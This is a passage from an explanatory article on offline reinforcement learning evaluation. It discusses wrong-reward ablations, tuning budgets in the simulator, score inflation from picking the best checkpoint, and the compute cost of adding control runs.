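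That result makes a reward ablation especially useful. TD3+BC both maximizes estimated value and copies recorded actions, so we cannot tell from its score alone how much each part contributes. The comparison does include behaviour cloning, which helps establish whether an algorithm improves on its data. Delays are another reason to run the ablation, because an algorithm may fail to connect a reward to an action taken much earlier.

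### Tuning budgets and chosen checkpoints

A score also depends on how much the researchers used the simulator to choose settings. Li and colleagues used 3,000 of their 7,500 D4RL training runs for this, testing eight trial agents in the simulator for each combination of algorithm, dataset and labels. The equivalent in a hospital would be trying eight unproven policies on patients before choosing one.

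OGBench's single-task versions allow a cleaner procedure. Park and colleagues mark one of the five tasks on each dataset as the default, and suggest that researchers could tune on it and then validate on the other four. Tuning and the final test then use different rewards. Because all five tasks share the same recordings, the tuned settings may still suit that dataset unusually well, so tuning on different datasets would be a stricter test.

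In their experiments, Park and colleagues kept most value-learning settings fixed across the benchmark but tuned the step that turns values into a policy separately for each category of dataset. They found results were more sensitive to that step. One of its settings, the weight on imitating recorded actions, can also change how much a score depends on the reward. Anyone running a reward ablation should therefore report results with the settings chosen for the true reward and with any settings tuned for the wrong rewards.

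Choosing when to stop training can inflate a score in the same way. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 40% and a researcher measures it ten times during training, using 50 attempts each time. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 51% on average, by chance alone. Park and colleagues instead average the last three measurements, so each agent's score is based on 750 attempts across the five goals.

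Published results may reflect this difference. An earlier paper reported success rates of 52% and 53% for QRL on the two D4RL ant mazes, using the best measurement from each run. Park and colleagues got 37% and 38% with their averaging. The implementations also differ, so the choice of measurement may not explain the whole gap.

### Adoption since 2023

Wrong-reward controls have spread mainly among researchers who study learned rewards, such as Choi and colleagues in 2024 and Zhou and Bıyık in 2026. Instead of using such controls, Yang and colleagues moved most of their evaluation away from D4RL.

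General comparisons of algorithms show little sign of the same habit. The standard evidence is still a table of true-reward scores, sometimes with behaviour cloning as a baseline. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* follows D4RL in normalizing its NeoRL scores and uses six other offline algorithms as baselines there. OGBench makes it harder for agents to succeed without the right goal, but its published results do not measure how often they still do.

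Computing time is one likely reason. Comparing ten algorithms on 15 datasets with ten seeds takes 1,500 training runs, and adding zero, random and negated rewards would raise that to 6,000. To check the claim that matters most in a typical paper, the researchers could retrain just their new algorithm and its closest rival with zero rewards on the three datasets where the two differ most. With ten seeds, that takes 60 runs. At the five and a half hours per run that Li and colleagues report, those runs would take about 330 hours, compared with 8,250 for the original table. If the researchers also change how episodes end, they need another 60 runs with the true reward on the altered data.
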